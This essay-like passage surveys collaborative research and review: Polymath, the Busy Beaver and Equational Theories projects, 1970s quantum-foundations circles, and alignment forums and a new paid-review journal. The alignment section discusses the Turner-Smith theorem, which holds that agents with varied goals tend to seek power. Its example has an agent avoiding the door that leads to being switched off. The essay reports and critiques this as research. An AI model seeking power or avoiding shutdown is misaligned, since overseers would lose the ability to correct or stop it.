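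The public record didn't solve every problem with credit either. In 2017 a supervisor commented on the Polymath rules that they hesitated to encourage a PhD student to join, because two people had apparently benefited from a recent project's discussion and then published a paper with the same title, without anyone else getting credit. Tao answered that dated comments can establish who had an idea first, and that experts who follow a project informally recognise its contributors. Such recognition helps people whom those experts might hire or recommend, but it is less useful to someone who must list publications on a grant application.

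### The Busy Beaver Challenge

The Busy Beaver Challenge couldn't rely on a few experts to read everything, as Polymath did, because its problem involved 181,385,789 separate cases and most of its contributors had no academic affiliation. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof and the community that produced it.

The problem concerns Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer. A machine has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a small table of rules. At every step it reads one cell. The rule for that symbol and the machine's current state gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. If there is no rule for that combination, the machine halts. When machines with *n* states start on a tape of zeros, some run forever and others halt. The Busy Beaver value, *S*(*n*), is the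 greatest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

By 1983 mathematicians had proved that the first four values of *S* are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this is *S*(5), someone had to show that every five-state machine that runs longer never halts. No program can decide for every machine whether it halts, so each kind of behaviour may need its own argument. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had proved the value for four states, predicted that nobody would ever prove *S*(5).

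Two people had made a lot of progress alone, but others had no practical way to confirm their claims. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, who goes by Skelet, published a program that left only 43 machines unsolved, written in about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal. Joachim Hertel reported in 2008 that he had 100 machines left after settling 900 by hand, but Blanchard and colleagues could find neither his code nor the 900 proofs.

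Georgiev had done much of the job, and done it well, nearly twenty years earlier, but in a form that others could hardly check. After the later collaborators simplified and improved one of his techniques, it settled more than 99.87% of the machines that don't simply repeat themselves. The thirteen hardest machines were all either on his list of 43 or among those he said he had solved by hand.

Tristan Stérin set up the Busy Beaver Challenge in 2022, with a website, a wiki and a chat server. About 400 people have posted on the server, and roughly 100 are active in a given month. Most contributors are students or work in software, some are anonymous, and most have never met.

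There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in the rules of a five-state machine, but many are redundant. If the first rule is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state, the machine moves right forever whatever its other nine rules are, so one case covers about 794 billion machines. Grouping machines like these, and those that differ only in the names of their states, reduces the total to about 181 million cases.

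Contributors then wrote "deciders", programs that each determine whether the machines in one family halt. Most deciders for machines that never halt look for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting situation, includes none where the machine halts, and contains the result of every step taken from within it. A machine with such a set can never halt. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines starts looping only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps.

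Contributors chose their own tasks rather than being assigned them. One person or a small group would pick a family of machines, write a decider in whatever programming language they liked and share it on the server. A public database showed how many machines were left, so everyone could see how the project was going and where help would be useful. Newcomers could find something to do, although many said the amount of discussion overwhelmed them. The project also needed "research maintainers", who kept track of what the group had learned.

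To catch mistakes, the group at first required every decider to have an ordinary written proof of correctness and a second implementation, written independently by someone else, that gave matching results. The organizers only hoped to use a proof assistant someday, but contributors who liked these tools started verifying pieces with them, and Maja Kądziołka and Jason Yuen proved twelve of the thirteen special cases in Coq. In spring 2024 a contributor called mxdys surprised the rest by releasing a complete proof, which combined two years of shared work with many new ideas. It generated and checked the full list of machines inside Coq, which the others had thought would be impractically slow.

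The proof has more than 27,000 lines, but a reader who trusts Coq has to check only the 121 that state the theorem and define its terms. The reader doesn't have to know who mxdys is or trust that they are competent. Coq experts have since reviewed the project, partly to make sure that the proof didn't exploit a bug in Coq itself.

However, a project that divides up a problem can settle billions of easy cases and still depend on one hard idea. One of the six-state machines, called Antihydra, amounts to a puzzle in number theory. The puzzle involves a sequence that starts at 8, in which each even number *x* is followed by 3*x*/2 and each odd *x* by (3*x* − 1)/2. The machine halts only if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. A probability argument suggests that this almost certainly never happens, but nobody had a proof when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. They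 predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of *S*(6).

### The Equational Theories Project

Tao began the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, shortly after the Busy Beaver announcement. Its organizers planned to use a proof assistant from the first day. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) give an unusually frank account of how they ran it.

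The project studied the simplest laws of algebra, which can apply to any operation, ◇, that combines two objects from a collection into one. The operation might satisfy the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*, or the associative law, *x* ◇ (*y* ◇ *z*) = (*x* ◇ *y*) ◇ *z*. The first law doesn't imply the second, and one counterexample is enough to show it. If *x* ◇ *y* is the average of the numbers *x* and *y*, the order makes no difference, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 is 2, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) is 1.

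There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times, so there are 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions of this kind. The project answered all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true.

The more than fifty contributors didn't have to prove 22 million theorems one by one, because some implications follow from others. If law A implies law B, and B implies C, then A implies C. Shortcuts like this let the group derive every true implication from 10,657 direct proofs. A computer search through operations on at most four objects quickly refuted 96.3% of the false implications, using 524 examples. General-purpose theorem-proving programs settled many of the rest. Perhaps two dozen questions needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several contributors several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

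The organizers listed tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A contributor claimed a task by leaving a comment, and a script prevented anyone else from claiming it. The contributor then submitted a proof, which Lean checked automatically and a person reviewed before it entered the collection. People could also pursue their own ideas without asking permission. A later arrival told the original members about a technique they hadn't known. The problems required little beyond basic abstract algebra, so people without graduate training could contribute. Mathematicians who had never used Lean could contribute too. The group working on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same system.

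Bolan and colleagues point out that Polymath's method would have broken down at this scale, because human moderators had to read and combine everything. Lean took over the fastest-growing part of that work. Its kernel, a small program at its core, checks each proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a professor, a teenager or an AI system. This was a real safeguard, because many of the informal proofs had serious errors.

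Lean couldn't check everything. It checks a proof against a statement, but people have to make sure the statement is the one they meant. If someone had misplaced a bracket in the associative law, Lean would have accepted correct proofs about the wrong law. Lean also couldn't prevent a faulty script from leading people to pursue thousands of mistaken conjectures. Even the last step, from the basic set of proofs to the complete table of 22 million answers, relied on programs outside Lean.

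For these reasons the organizers had more to do than the automation suggests. Bolan and colleagues compare them to the senior scientists in a large laboratory, who have to understand the whole project and spend most of their time helping others. They mainly regret working out this role as they went along. With too few maintainers early on, nobody noticed that Lean's mathematical library already had a theory the project needed, so contributors built their own version.

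They credit the success to a clear goal with a measurable endpoint, parts that people could work on separately, and questions that ranged from trivial to very hard, so contributors could test a method on easy cases first. They also say that using automatic provers so early was efficient but may have led the group to miss proofs that would have taught people more.

### What a conceptual problem lacks

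Projects could use more people when their work divided easily. Gowers deliberately chose a problem that didn't divide, and about six people did most of the work. The Equational Theories Project split into millions of questions and kept more than fifty people busy. Easy checking also affected who could contribute. Polymath's core consisted of professionals Gowers already knew, while anonymous programmers did some of the most important work on *S*(5). Part of that difference surely comes from the subject, since writing deciders suits programmers. But without Coq, mathematicians would have had to decide how much to trust a very long argument from someone they had never heard of.

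Active organizers are the easiest of these conditions to reproduce, because a group working on a conceptual problem can appoint people to summarize discussions and welcome newcomers, just as a mathematical project can.

A precise goal is much harder to supply, and a project can struggle without one. The Tricki, an open database of mathematical techniques that Gowers started, had no final question to answer. Pease and colleagues report that its contributors weren't motivated enough, and it lost out to MathOverflow, a site where people ask specific questions and get answers.

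Suppose a network tried to define what it means for a system to have goals. It could collect ten definitions and twenty test cases, such as a thermostat, a chess program and an ant colony, and hand out the 200 combinations as separate tasks. A proof assistant could check what follows from each definition. But one contributor would reject a definition because it counts a thermostat as having goals, and another would see nothing wrong with that. The number of finished tasks would be a poor measure of how close the group was to a good definition.

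In each of the three mathematical projects, a few people had defined the problem before most contributors joined. Tibor Radó defined the Busy Beaver game in 1962, and the subject of Tao's project was chosen partly because it would suit a large group. During the Equational Theories Project, its maintainers still had to review the definitions themselves, because no software could do it. Reviewing definitions is most of the work on a conceptual problem, so a proof assistant would save a network much less effort there.

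Precise projects did produce new questions. The Antihydra puzzle came from people trying to classify machines. Members of the Equational Theories Project noticed that the finite examples of one little-known structure always seemed to have *n*² or 2*n*² elements, and left the proof as an open problem. A network might therefore do better on a conceptual problem if it starts with a related precise question and watches for surprises. Someone would still have to choose that question well, and a proof assistant can't check that choice.

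## Quantum foundations outside the universities in the 1970s and 1980s

In 1964 John Bell, a physicist at the European laboratory CERN, found a precise question in a long dispute about what quantum mechanics means. The theory often gives only the probability of each result. Albert Einstein suspected that it left out further properties of particles, called hidden variables, which fix the results in advance. Most physicists thought Niels Bohr had answered Einstein in the 1930s, and they trusted a proof by John von Neumann that hidden variables were impossible. But David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables in 1952, and Freire (2022), in *Alain Aspect's experiments on Bell's theorem*, notes that ten years later nobody could reconcile it with von Neumann's proof.

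Bell showed that von Neumann had assumed something a hidden-variable theory doesn't have to satisfy. In Bohm's theory, though, a measurement on one particle could instantly affect another one far away. Bell proved that every hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics must have this strange feature.

### What Bell's theorem says

One later version of the argument needs only simple arithmetic. A source sends pairs of photons in opposite directions, one to Alice and one to Bob. Each of them sets a polarizing filter to one of two angles and writes down +1 if the photon passes and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose hidden variables fix what each photon would do at either angle, and nothing Alice does affects Bob's photon, or the reverse. Call Alice's two possible results *A*₁ and *A*₂, and Bob's *B*₁ and *B*₂. Then take

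*S* = *A*₁*B*₁ + *A*₁*B*₂ + *A*₂*B*₁ − *A*₂*B*₂ = *A*₁(*B*₁ + *B*₂) + *A*₂(*B*₁ − *B*₂)

Bob's two results are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. This makes *S* either 2 or −2 for every pair, so its average must lie between −2 and 2. Alice and Bob can't measure all four results on one pair, but they can estimate the average of each product from different pairs, as long as their choice of angles is unrelated to the hidden variables.

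Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, for suitable angles. In 1982 Alain Aspect's team in France measured 2.697, where quantum mechanics predicted 2.70 for their equipment. Theories like Bohm's are consistent with this result because they allow influences at a distance.

### A bad subject for a career

Murgueitio Ramírez reports in *On how Epistemological Letters changed the foundations of quantum mechanics* that for three years nobody but Bell cited his 1964 paper. The physicist Léon Rosenfeld told Bell that his search was "a waste of your talent". The editor of *Physical Review* had a policy of rejecting papers on quantum foundations unless they were mathematical and made new quantitative predictions. When Aspect came to discuss his planned experiment, Bell first asked whether he had a permanent position.

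John Clauser and Stuart Freedman published the first test of Bell's inequality with visible light in 1972, at Berkeley, and Clauser then failed to get a permanent academic job. *Philosophy Enters the Optics Laboratory* (Freire, 2006) reports that a department chairman asked one of Clauser's supporters whether the work was "real physics", and that Clauser recalled his former adviser calling it "junk science" in letters. But physics jobs were scarce for everyone, with 1,053 applicants for 53 jobs in 1971, so it is hard to say how much of Clauser's trouble came from his subject. Richard Holt, who ran a rival experiment at Harvard, remembered a lack of interest there more than hostility. Some of the people involved also told the author David Wick that the work had not harmed their careers, but Freire's evidence about Clauser contradicts this.

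### A newsletter without referees

From November 1973 to October 1984, a small Swiss foundation published 36 issues of *Epistemological Letters*, a duplicated newsletter on hidden variables. It went by post to about 180 people, according to The Information Philosopher's entry on the newsletter. The mailing list included Bell, Bohm and the Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner, as well as philosophers at the start of their careers. About 60 people wrote for it. The philosopher François Bonsack edited it, with informal help from Abner Shimony, who had doctorates in philosophy and physics.

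Only the editors, if anyone, reviewed contributions before they went out. A statement on the back cover, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Epistemological Letters* archive, invited "confrontation and ripening of ideas" before publication in a proper journal. This made the newsletter more like an internet forum than a journal. Murgueitio Ramírez counted more than 70 original contributions and more than 120 responses. The editors numbered them so that readers could follow an argument across issues. Number 5.3, for example, was the third reply to the fifth original contribution.

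The discussion that best shows what this achieved began with objections to Bell's derivation. In 1975 the editor invited Bell to answer them, and Bell's reply explained what he meant by locality more clearly than his 1964 paper had. His next paper there drew sixteen responses over five years. In one, Shimony, Clauser and Michael Horne questioned the assumption that the experimenters' choice of settings is unrelated to the hidden variables. Their exchange with Bell is still a classic on that point.

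Some readers changed their minds about Bell's theorem. Bonsack had doubted that it was conclusive but eventually wrote that it was beyond doubt. But Georges Lochak, a former student of the hidden-variable theorist Louis de Broglie, was still arguing in 1978 that the theorem settled nothing about hidden variables.

Murgueitio Ramírez credits the newsletter with much of the field's growth, but this is hard to test. Authors in ordinary journals rarely cited it. Citations of Bell's 1964 paper rose while the newsletter was running, but laboratories were also reporting their first results in those years. The newsletter is also weak evidence about people without research jobs. Bell and Shimony, who worked at CERN and Boston University, needed somewhere to argue informally but didn't need the newsletter to earn a living.

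### The Fundamental Fysiks Group

The Fundamental Fysiks Group was further from the mainstream. Two Berkeley graduate students, Elizabeth Rauscher and George Weissmann, founded it in 1975, and other members included Jack Sarfatti, Saul-Paul Sirag and Fred Alan Wolf. David Kaiser's *How the Hippies Saved Physics* (2011) describes the members as underemployed physicists at a time of severe funding cuts. Even this group depended on an institution for a meeting room, which it used every week at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

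Their main interest was the paranormal, as the historian Silvan Schweber (2011) points out in a review of *How the Hippies Saved Physics*. They hoped that entanglement, the quantum link between separated particles that Bell had studied, would explain telepathy. They also had dealings with the CIA, and the best-known paper to come out of their circle thanks the Esalen Institute, a centre of the New Age movement.

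That paper was by Nick Herbert, a peripheral member who gave a post office box in Boulder Creek, California, as his address. In 1979 he circulated a scheme for sending signals faster than light. When Bob measures one photon of an entangled pair, Alice's photon takes on a matching polarization. Bob can measure either plane polarization (vertical or horizontal) or circular polarization (left or right). Herbert proposed that Alice pass her photon through a half-wave plate, a piece of optical material. A circularly polarized photon would set the plate turning but a plane-polarized one would not, so Alice could tell which measurement Bob had chosen.

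Ghirardi (2013), in *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning*, recalls how he and Tullio Weber refuted Herbert's proposal. For a single photon, the plate would behave as Herbert described only if it were infinitely massive, and then no photon could turn it. In 1980 they and Alberto Rimini published a general proof that a measurement on one particle of an entangled pair can't send a signal to the other. This probably prompted Herbert to add a device that copies photons, which the proof didn't cover.

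### Finding the flaw

Herbert called the new scheme FLASH. Alice can't discover the polarization of a single photon, because one measurement gives only one yes-or-no answer. A detector for vertical light always registers a vertical photon, never registers a horizontal one, and registers a circular one half the time. But with many identical copies of the photon, she could make every kind of measurement. Herbert thought a laser tube could supply the copies.

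Suppose the tube makes 400 copies and Alice sends 100 to each of four detectors, for vertical (V), horizontal (H), left circular (L) and right circular (R) light. She would count roughly the following numbers.

| Bob measures | Alice's photon | V | H | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plane | V | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| plane | H | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| circular | L | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| circular | R | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |

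One detector always registers nothing. If that detector is V or H, Bob measured plane polarization, and if it is L or R, he measured circular polarization. So Alice would know his choice instantly at any distance.

Herbert sent the paper to the journal *Foundations of Physics* in 1981. Asher Peres, one of the referees, knew it had to be wrong because it contradicted relativity. But Herbert's argument didn't use relativity, so the mistake had to be somewhere else.

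The mistake was the copying. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that whatever a device does to V and to H also determines what it does to any combination of them. Two copies are enough to show the problem. A tube that copies plane-polarized photons turns V into VV and H into HH. A right-circular photon is an equal combination of the two. Leaving out a phase factor, which doesn't affect the conclusion, we can write it as (V + H)/√2. The tube must turn this into

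(VV + HH)/√2

but two true copies would be

(V + H)/√2 × (V + H)/√2 = (VV + VH + HV + HH)/2

These are different states. If Alice tests both photons for V or H, the results from the tube's output always match, while those from true copies would disagree half the time. So a device that copies V and H perfectly can't also copy R and L. No device can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem.

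Herbert's signal also disappears, because with a tube that copies V and H, Alice is equally likely to see the first or second row of the table, whatever Bob measures.

### When an error is useful

Ghirardi, the other referee, recommended rejection, and his April 1981 report already contained this argument. He didn't publish it at the time, which he later called a mistake. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name* (2002), Peres explains that he recommended publication because he expected that finding the error would lead to "significant progress". In August 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek submitted a proof to *Nature*, and Dennis Dieks submitted another to *Physics Letters* within a week. All three were responding to Herbert. The theorem later became important in quantum cryptography, because an eavesdropper can't keep a perfect copy of an unknown quantum message.

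The connection between Herbert's error and these proofs is unusually well documented, but the theorem didn't depend on Herbert. In *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*, Ortigoso (2017) identified an explicit proof in a 1970 paper by James Park, in the first issue of the same journal that published FLASH. Park had used the result as a step towards something else and didn't mention it in his abstract. Ortigoso could find only 11 citations of the paper, none of them for the proof. Park's proof had gone unnoticed when Herbert's exciting but wrong claim led several able physicists to look for the same result. Even the *Nature* proof was cited by other papers only 29 times in its first ten years, and heavy citation began around 1998, when quantum information had become an active field.

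Ghirardi describes a long series of faster-than-light proposals since the 1970s. Physicists could refute the ones before FLASH with results they already had. FLASH was more useful because it was specific enough for a reader to find the exact step that failed, and because no well-known result ruled that step out. It would therefore be risky to conclude that journals should print more papers their referees know are wrong.

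### How much the group mattered

Kaiser claims that the Fundamental Fysiks Group made room again for speculation about what physics means, rescued Bell's theorem from a decade of obscurity, and set off the work that led to the no-cloning theorem. Schweber accepts that Herbert deserves credit for prompting that last theorem, but thinks the group's link to quantum encryption was much weaker. He rejects the claim about Bell's theorem, and the dates support him. The group first met in May 1975, but Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt had turned Bell's theorem into a practical experiment in 1969, and there was a 350-page book on hidden variables by 1973.

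Italy also had a separate revival. *The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics in Post-War Italy's Cultural Context* (2020) describes young physicists who hoped to use Bell's work to show where quantum mechanics failed. The experiments supported quantum mechanics instead, but dozens of Italians kept working on the subject. This makes it less likely that the revival depended on a few people in Berkeley.

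Freire's history gives the main role to laboratories. Between 1972 and 1982, eight teams carried out eleven experiments on Bell's theorem. Clauser could run his experiment because Charles Townes, a Nobel laureate at Berkeley, directed money and a doctoral student to it. Edward Fry in Texas failed to get a grant for a test of hidden variables, so he applied elsewhere and presented the test as one of many uses for his equipment. In his review, *How the Hippies Saved Physics by David Kaiser*, the physicist Chad Orzel writes that Kaiser says too little about new technology, such as better sources of entangled photons. The increasing speed of the experiments supports this point. Clauser and Freedman needed 200 hours of data in 1972, Fry's tunable laser reduced this to 80 minutes in 1976, and Aspect's runs took 100 seconds.

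### What others could use, check and learn

Other people built a great deal on Bell's theorem and, after a delay, on no-cloning, but not on the group's main project. Sachrajda (2012), in another review titled *How the Hippies Saved Physics*, calls the search for links with parapsychology fruitless. Only the people who refuted Herbert's signalling schemes found them useful.

Physicists could catch wrong claims because they agreed on the mathematics of quantum mechanics even when they disagreed about its meaning. Experimental mistakes were harder to find. Holt and Francis Pipkin at Harvard got a result that contradicted quantum mechanics, distrusted it and never published it. Clauser, who was hoping for such a result, repeated their experiment with different polarizers and got one that agreed with quantum mechanics. He and Shimony later suggested that strained glass in the Harvard apparatus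 had caused the error. But no experiment decided which interpretation was correct, and the physicists who had worked to reopen the question continued to support different ones. Alignment researchers can hope for a similar partial success, where a precise result rules out some answers and leaves the larger question open.

Newcomers could learn the subject, but mostly with help from people who had posts. Aspect started after a colleague at an optics institute near Paris gave him a pile of Bell's papers, and he then brought students into his experiments. Summer schools and a 1976 meeting in Sicily introduced people who had been working separately. Finding a job was harder. Clauser's work on quantum foundations did not get him one, and he moved on to nuclear fusion and X-ray imaging. In 2010 he shared the Wolf Prize with Aspect and Anton Zeilinger for his foundations work.

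## Online forums and a new journal as quality control

*Epistemological Letters* printed arguments and relied on its readers to find mistakes afterward. This worked in quantum foundations partly because the readers agreed on the mathematics. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum do the same, but their readers often disagree about what counts as a mistake.

### How readers judge a post

The Alignment Forum opened in October 2018 and replaced a smaller site from about 2015, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wanted established researchers to discuss new ideas there and newcomers to join in. They wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put the same effort into a conference or a journal.

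Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and submit a post, although moderators check what new users write. Only approved members can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, where other users can comment, and good LessWrong posts by non-members can also appear on the Alignment Forum. Neither forum requires peer review, so the first test of a post is whether a knowledgeable reader replies.

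Readers also vote posts up or down, and votes count for more from users whose own writing has earned many votes. Comments have a second scale for agreement, so a reader can reward a well-argued comment and still reject its conclusion. Posts have only one scale, so a high score may mean that a post is correct or just that people enjoyed it. Votes also come without reasons, like the announcements that could mislead a group in the marble experiment.

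Since 2019 LessWrong has tried to correct first impressions with an annual review. Each winter, users nominate posts from the previous calendar year that still seem valuable, review them, and then vote. Each voter has a fixed number of points, and each extra vote for the same post uses more points than the one before, which discourages people from putting all their points into a favourite. Authors often review their own posts and say what they would now change.

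### A theorem about power

One post that went through this whole process appeared in December 2019. In it, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Logan Smith gave a mathematical argument that agents with very different goals would often seek power. Philosophers had already argued for this in words.

In a small example, an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads only to being switched off, while the second leads to a room from which the agent can reach any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is given a random value from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best plan starts with the second door three times out of four. Turner and Smith proved similar results for a much wider class of environments.

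Wentworth reviewed the post about a year later and called it excellent. He thought its definition of power was basically correct, but he objected to its model, which treats the world as a bare collection of states and so can't explain which features of a real environment make power useful. In 2021 Turner and four co-authors published a more developed version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, where academic referees also examined the argument.

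A more serious problem is that the theorem may not apply to real AI systems. It describes perfectly optimal behaviour for a goal drawn at random, but training doesn't draw goals at random or produce perfectly optimal systems. Turner himself later warned readers not to treat the theorem as strong evidence about trained systems. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár of Google DeepMind extended the argument to trained agents, but they needed further assumptions.

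Other people built on the post, and the annual review produced detailed criticism from someone who had worked through the argument. But Turner was at a university, so this is evidence about the forum more than about independent researchers. It also shows the limits of both kinds of review, since referees can confirm that a theorem is correct without settling whether its assumptions fit the systems people worry about.

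### What studies of the literature measure

*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, is the main early overview of this literature. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts, along with papers from elsewhere, and found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. Most posts had few authors. Theory tended to appear on the forum, while applied work went to preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. Kirchner and colleagues thought the field's emphasis on speed had made it opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a separate 2022 survey in which about half the respondents called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research. The field has grown so much since then that these findings may no longer hold.

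Newer network studies mostly leave out the forums. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences to see whether people who study AI safety work with people who study AI ethics, meaning present harms such as biased decisions. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one of the two groups. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 89.7%, so a fairly small number of people provide many of the links between the groups. However, the division looks less complete when authors are classified by the terms in their papers, since 51% of those in this network used terms from both fields.

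Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, asked whether the two fields discuss each other's ideas. They used a language model to classify the full text of about 3,500 papers, and it rated 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. Only 163 papers engaged substantially. Their collection includes preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much new safety work never goes through peer review, but it doesn't cover forum posts as such.

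These results suggest that alignment researchers get little criticism from one group of outsiders who might question their assumptions. They don't show that criticism inside the field is poor, since most papers in any subject ignore neighbouring subjects. Neither study counts how often academic papers cite forum posts. Such a count would be hard to interpret, because someone who uses Turner's theorem will normally cite the conference paper rather than the earlier forum post.

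There is also little evidence on whether votes predict later judgement. Comparing a post's score in its first month with its result in the annual review a year later would be a weak test, because people are more likely to nominate posts they remember, which tend to be the popular ones, and many of the same users vote both times. A strong correlation could mean that the first votes were accurate or that the community had kept its original opinion. A better test would be to have specialists who had never seen the scores judge a random sample of posts, including unpopular ones.

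### Peer review as a comparison

Ordinary peer review is less reliable than its reputation suggests. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted only about 22.5% of papers. In half of the disagreements, or 13% of all the papers, the first committee accepted the paper and the second rejected it. The second committee therefore rejected about 58% of the papers the first had accepted (13/22.5). If the committees had chosen at random, it would have rejected 77.5%.

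The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 23% of them, and again about half of the list of accepted papers would have changed with a different committee.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later followed up on the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but higher scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that came out elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Wentworth and Hubinger guessed the same about their own judgement of grant applications.

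Forum votes would therefore not have to be very accurate to match a conference committee. The bigger difference is coverage. A conference assigns several reviewers to every paper, including dull papers by unknown authors, while a forum post may get twenty expert comments or none. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began in 2026, say that forum feedback is extremely uneven and that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. They have an interest in saying so, but Wentworth's account of the forums agrees with theirs.

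Publication in a conventional venue doesn't guarantee that anyone has independently checked a result either. In a pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about testing them for unsafe behaviour, two about interpreting their inner workings and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

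With no positive cases among *n* papers, the upper end of Navaie's 95% interval is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), which is 27.8% for ten papers. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The pilot can't support so strong a conclusion, because one person did all the coding and the sample contained no forum posts. Its measure also misses most replications, because they are finished after the paper appears and so can't be cited in it. The first paper on emergent misalignment, for example, could not have cited the many teams that later studied the effect. Searching for later work that tests each paper would be a fairer measure.

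Navaie plans a full study with at least thirty papers and a second coder. If it also finds no independent checks, the upper limit will fall to about 11%. Until then, the pilot is a reason to suspect that independent checks are rare before publication, but it provides little evidence of how often they happen afterward. Nine of the ten papers in the pilot did discuss their own limitations.

### Text written with language models

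Language models have worsened the shortage of careful readers. A long technical post used to show that its author had put in some effort. Now a model can produce one in a minute, and a reader may need an hour to discover that the argument is empty.

In March 2025, LessWrong's moderators responded to a growing number of machine-written submissions, many from new users, with a policy on AI writing. Under the policy, people may use AI, but an essay copied from a model usually won't meet the site's standards. Authors should leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand and, as a rough guide, spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI-assisted text. Moderators can't observe whether authors do this, so they have to judge from the text. The Alignment Forum is better protected because it restricts who can post.

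These rules probably hurt honest newcomers somewhat. When busy readers can't use fluent writing to tell a serious stranger from a careless one, they have more reason to rely on names they already know. This makes it harder for independent researchers without a university affiliation or a track record to get the criticism that would help them improve.

The Alignment Journal has a more permissive policy. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for every claim, and reviewers must disclose their use. The editors plan to check incoming papers with software that detects machine-written text, because they find that easily identified AI-generated text is usually poor. A positive result would only prompt the editor to look more closely. One reader suggested that authors pay a deposit, which they would lose if reviewers rejected their paper as junk. Jess Riedel, one of the two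 managing editors, replied that *Quantum*, a physics journal that readily waives its fees, has not been overrun with junk, apparently because its editors reject weak papers before they reach reviewers.

### Paying for careful readers

The journal's main idea is that good reviewing is scarce because reviewers get little for it. Its founders tested paying reviewers on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series on mathematical alignment research. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 to the reviewer who wrote a public summary. Papers averaged two and a half reviews, at a total cost of about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors' replies, perhaps because their payment didn't depend on it.

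The Alignment Journal proposed higher rates for the journal itself in April 2026. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, and this fee would double for excellent work. The reviewer would also get $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The founders think an average of $3,000 per paper is reasonable, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

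The founders also warn that editors might favour their friends, reviewers might quarrel over whether their work was excellent, and academics elsewhere might see the payments as a way of pocketing charitable money. Most government researchers can't accept payment, so the journal would let them direct it to a charity. The founders say they will change or abandon the payments if these cause harm.

Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, but the journal publishes their names by default once it accepts a paper. Readers of an ordinary journal see only the outcome of the review, but here one reviewer writes a summary for them. This summary, first called a "reviewer abstract" and now a "review summary", explains what the paper achieves, what it assumes and who should read it.

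An example from ODYSSEY, on updateless decision theory, shows what such a summary adds. Wei Dai proposed the theory on LessWrong in 2009. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have paid on heads. An agent that decides after seeing heads will refuse, because paying gains it nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × $10,000) − (0.5 × $100), or $4,950. The agent would therefore want to rewrite itself as one that pays. An agent that follows Dai's theory doesn't need to rewrite itself, because it chooses the best policy in advance and sticks to it.

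Abram Demski writes in the paper that the first published proofs that the theory would choose itself in this way came only in 2025, sixteen years after Dai's post, and relied on strong assumptions. His paper makes a new attempt. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explains its two main theorems in ordinary language and warns that they too rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognize each other and coordinate. He adds that readers hoping for surprising mathematics may be disappointed, since the paper's value lies in clarifying the concepts. Someone new to the subject would learn far more from this review than from a vote count.

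However, authors who dislike the summary and can't get the reviewers to change it can withdraw the paper, and then the journal publishes nothing. Reviewers may soften a criticism to avoid that. The founders worried about conflict at ODYSSEY but report very little of it. The journal also publishes no summary of papers it rejects, so other researchers can't learn from those papers' mistakes unless a reviewer posts comments elsewhere.

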